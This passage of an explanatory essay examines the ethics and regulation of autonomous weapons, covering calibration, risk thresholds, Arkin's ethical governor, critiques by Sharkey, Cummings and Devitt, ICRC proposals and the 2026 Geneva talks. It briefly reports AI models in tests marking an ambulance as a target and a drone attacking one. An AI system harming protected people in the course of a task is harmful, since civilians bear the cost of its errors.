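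Another difficulty is that each person belongs to many groups. Of all the men scored 0.99, 99% may be fighters, while only 86% of those in farmland are. For a man in farmland, 0.86 seems the fairer figure, but he also belongs to the smaller group of men in farmland at harvest time. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018) devised multicalibration, a method that adjusts scores until they are accurate for a very large number of overlapping groups. This narrows the problem but can't supply data for a group that contains only one man.

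### Killing at a known risk

A criminal court can acquit whenever its evidence is weak, and the consequences are usually tolerable. But soldiers who hold fire may lose a battle or their lives, so some philosophers think it is better to ask how much risk of killing an innocent person is permissible.

A fixed threshold of certainty gives strange results when there is more than one target. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who will start an avalanche and kill ten people unless someone shoots him. He may be doing it deliberately or have no idea. With numbers added, suppose the rule is that shooting requires a 95% chance that the skier is guilty. Two skiers on two slopes are each 96% likely to be guilty, so the rule permits both shots. But the chance that both are guilty is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92%, so the same rule forbids shooting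 the pair.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch (2008) reply that the protection against being killed belongs to each person separately. Nobody has a complaint about the pair, and neither skier has one of his own because the evidence about each was good enough.

This reply suits a sniper better than a commander. If a commander orders the release of 100 drones, each of which will attack one target at a calibrated confidence of 0.99, there is a 37% chance that none of the attacks will be wrongful. The commander makes one decision, has no evidence about any individual, and can expect about one wrongful attack. A person-by-person standard then has to apply to the weapon's evidence at the moment of attack, so whether the standard is met depends on the quality of the confidence score.

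Seth Lazar argues in *Risky Killing and the Ethics of War* (2015) that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was, when the killer acted, that the victim was innocent. On this view, killing a farmer when the probability that he is a fighter is 0.91 is a greater wrong than killing him when it is 0.999. If Lazar is right, a governor that records only "combatant: true" discards the probability, which affects how serious the wrong is.

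### A weapon that can afford to wait

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues that a robot only has to behave better than human soldiers, not perfectly, and that its large advantage is having no life to protect. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't slow down because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait until it is sure, even if that means losing the robot.

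He has evidence that the standard is not high. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about 10% admitted mistreating them. People also misinterpret what they see to fit what they expect. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system showed the aircraft climbing while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

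The replies accept that soldiers have faults but dispute the comparison. A drone with a short battery life, flying through jamming at 100 kilometres an hour, can't wait for long, and a commander who wants results may not let it. Comparing error rates requires measured rates for soldiers in the same situations, and these hardly exist. Two soldiers may also disagree about a farmer carrying a tool, while 1,000 drones with the same network will all make the same mistake about every farmer carrying that tool. The legal test applies to each attack, so an attack that ignored an avoidable doubt is unlawful even if the weapon does better than soldiers on average.

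Noel Sharkey, a British computer scientist, doubts that machines can distinguish fighters from civilians at all. *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) argues that sensors and vision software cannot do so, especially where fighters wear no uniform, and that robots lack the common sense to interpret what people are doing. His most durable point is that Protocol I defines a civilian as anyone who is not a member of the armed forces or a similar group, which gives programmers no description of a civilian to encode.

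Vision software has improved so much since 2012 that Sharkey's general verdict on it is out of date for large objects in clear conditions. His point about definitions also has an answer, because a negative definition of civilians means the software has to recognise only fighters and can treat everybody else as a civilian. That works in a war between uniformed armies. In other wars the law allows attacks on civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and that depends on what a person is doing and why. The models in Vals AI's tests could name an ambulance and still marked it as a target, which suggests that recognising objects was the easier part of Sharkey's problem.

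### Certifying what the weapon perceives

Missy Cummings, the former Navy pilot who explained why the Air Force's missile detector was brittle, wants regulators to concentrate on perception. In her 2019 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?*, she argues that requiring a person to approve each attack may protect civilians less than its supporters hope, because tired people under time pressure are poor at identifying targets. She would have people choose the objective beforehand and certify, through testing, that the weapon identifies it at least as well as a person would.

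This focuses effort on the labels, which are the weakest part of the hybrid design because they are hard to verify, unlike the governor's rules. But certification then has to rest on trials, which are limited in their ability to catch rare errors or anticipate what an inventive enemy will do.

Cummings's later and stricter position paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), argues that governments should not let generative models control, direct or guide any weapon, because such models make things up unpredictably. This is consistent with her certification scheme, which is open to any system that can pass, because she thinks generative models can't. These models have improved since, but a better average score wouldn't answer her objection unless someone could also establish an upper limit on how often they still make things up.

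Kate Devitt, an Australian philosopher who has worked on defence robotics, asks what would make a weapon's labels count as something like knowledge. Her chapter *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) proposes a "Bayesian virtue epistemology". In the Bayesian half, the system holds probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives. The virtue half comes from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who compares a belief to an archer's shot. A shot can hit the target, it can be skilful, and it can hit because it was skilful. If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and a second blows it back, it hits the target by luck.

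A network that labels a vehicle "military truck" because it recognised the muddy track underneath may be right, but only by luck. It would fail Devitt's standard, though it might pass a test of accuracy. She offers the standard to the lawyers who review new weapons, and doesn't use it to argue for or against building them.

The proposal is more demanding than calibration, which ignores why a system succeeds. It is also less definite, because Devitt's framework does not set how much skill is enough. A system that updates on ten nearly identical frames will become very certain without good reason. This kind of skill also holds only in suitable conditions, so the weapon would need to detect when it had left them, which the encoders that stayed confident under thick cloud could not do.

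### Keeping autonomous weapons away from people

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons however accurate they are. In a working paper for the last round of expert talks in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting those designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict the others to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and missile launchers. The Straits Times' *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* reports that the ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour is unpredictable.

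The best argument for treating people and objects differently as targets is that a person's legal protection can change in a second, when he surrenders, is wounded or stops fighting, while a tank remains a tank. The evidence for that change may be a gesture that fills only a few pixels. The moral argument is that a machine that kills people by matching them to a profile treats them as data, even when the match is correct.

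A rule limiting weapons to objects that are military by nature would also have excluded the apparent target in Zaporizhzhia, because a propane tank can become a military objective only through its use.

One reply to the moral argument is that a soldier killed by a frightened conscript dies with no more dignity than one killed by a machine. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that a ban would give up any lives a more careful machine might save. A rule that allows these weapons to attack only objects can still lead to deaths, because there may be people inside the vehicles they attack. It also still depends on a classifier. The drone in the worked example was allowed to attack only military trucks, but it attacked an ambulance.

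### Whether a veto can only help

Supporters of a governor answer many of these worries by arguing that it can only block attacks, never propose them. In their view, the worst result of a false label from the network is an attack that would have happened without the governor.

If a governor can only refuse attacks, it can't increase the number of wrongful attacks from a fixed list of proposals, because the approved attacks are a subset of the proposed ones. Georgia Tech's governor also searches for another weapon or release point, which can move an explosion from people the system detected to people it missed.

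The list is not fixed, however, because commanders decide how many weapons to launch and where. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

wrongful attacks = N × w × (1 − c)

where N is the number of proposed attacks, w is the share of them that are wrongful and c is the share of wrongful ones that the governor catches. With 100 proposed attacks, 5% of them wrongful and no governor, the result is 5. A governor that catches 80% brings it down to 1. If commanders then feel safe enough to propose 300 attacks, some of them in towns, so that 10% are wrongful, the result is 300 × 0.10 × 0.20, or 6. The governor works exactly as well as before, and more people die wrongly than without it.

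Evidence from other fields on whether people behave like this is mixed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules for American cars had saved few lives because drivers took more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav looked for the same effect in seat-belt laws in 2003 and found no significant sign of it. In the military, unnamed officials have claimed that some Central Command staff expected Maven, a planning tool, to flag stale intelligence.

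A stronger concern, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that reviewers may approve an autonomous weapon only because it has a governor. The weapon should then be compared with having no such weapon, and each wrongful attack it makes is an added one unless it replaces something worse, which it might. If those 300 attacks replaced 300 artillery strikes, 15% of which would have hit civilians, wrongful attacks would fall from 45 to 6. The claim that a veto can only help therefore depends on what commanders would have done without the weapon, which a test of the governor can't measure.

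### The Geneva talks of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its member states decide by consensus, so a few of them can block a decision. A Group of Governmental Experts spent three years drafting the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026.

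According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report dropped references to predictability and reliability, which are closely related to calibration, as well as explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. It is less clear when predictability and reliability were removed. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project, recorded before the March session that some participants already regretted the loss of earlier agreed language on them. Neither word occurs in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft. They may have returned in a later draft and been removed again, or Human Rights Watch may have been comparing the report with an older version.

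That draft specified no error rate, but it did contain a rule with a similar purpose. The rule would forbid the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. Under the draft, states should also test their weapons, including with realistic simulations, and review any change that significantly affects how a weapon identifies targets. An army that retrains its network every few weeks would have to do a review each time.

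Much would depend on what "anticipated" means. A commander whose drone wrongly attacks one vehicle in 1,000 can anticipate how many mistakes it will make, but not which ones. If anticipating the number is enough, well-measured error rates become the main evidence that a weapon is lawful. If a commander must foresee what the weapon will strike, calibration matters much less, and the ICRC's remark that users will not know who or what they hit becomes an argument for prohibition.

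A few days after the final text was adopted, the group's chair told delegates that its measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, according to an unofficial machine transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard.

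The review conference met from 16 to 20 November and ended in the early hours of the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules but did not succeed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord by 2028. The expert group's mandate is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

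Neither account of the outcome mentions a decision on reliability, predictability or any level of certainty. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding treaty was still possible. Such a treaty has wide support. The Straits Times reports that 163 states voted for negotiations in October and five voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel. It also reports that Washington had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text.
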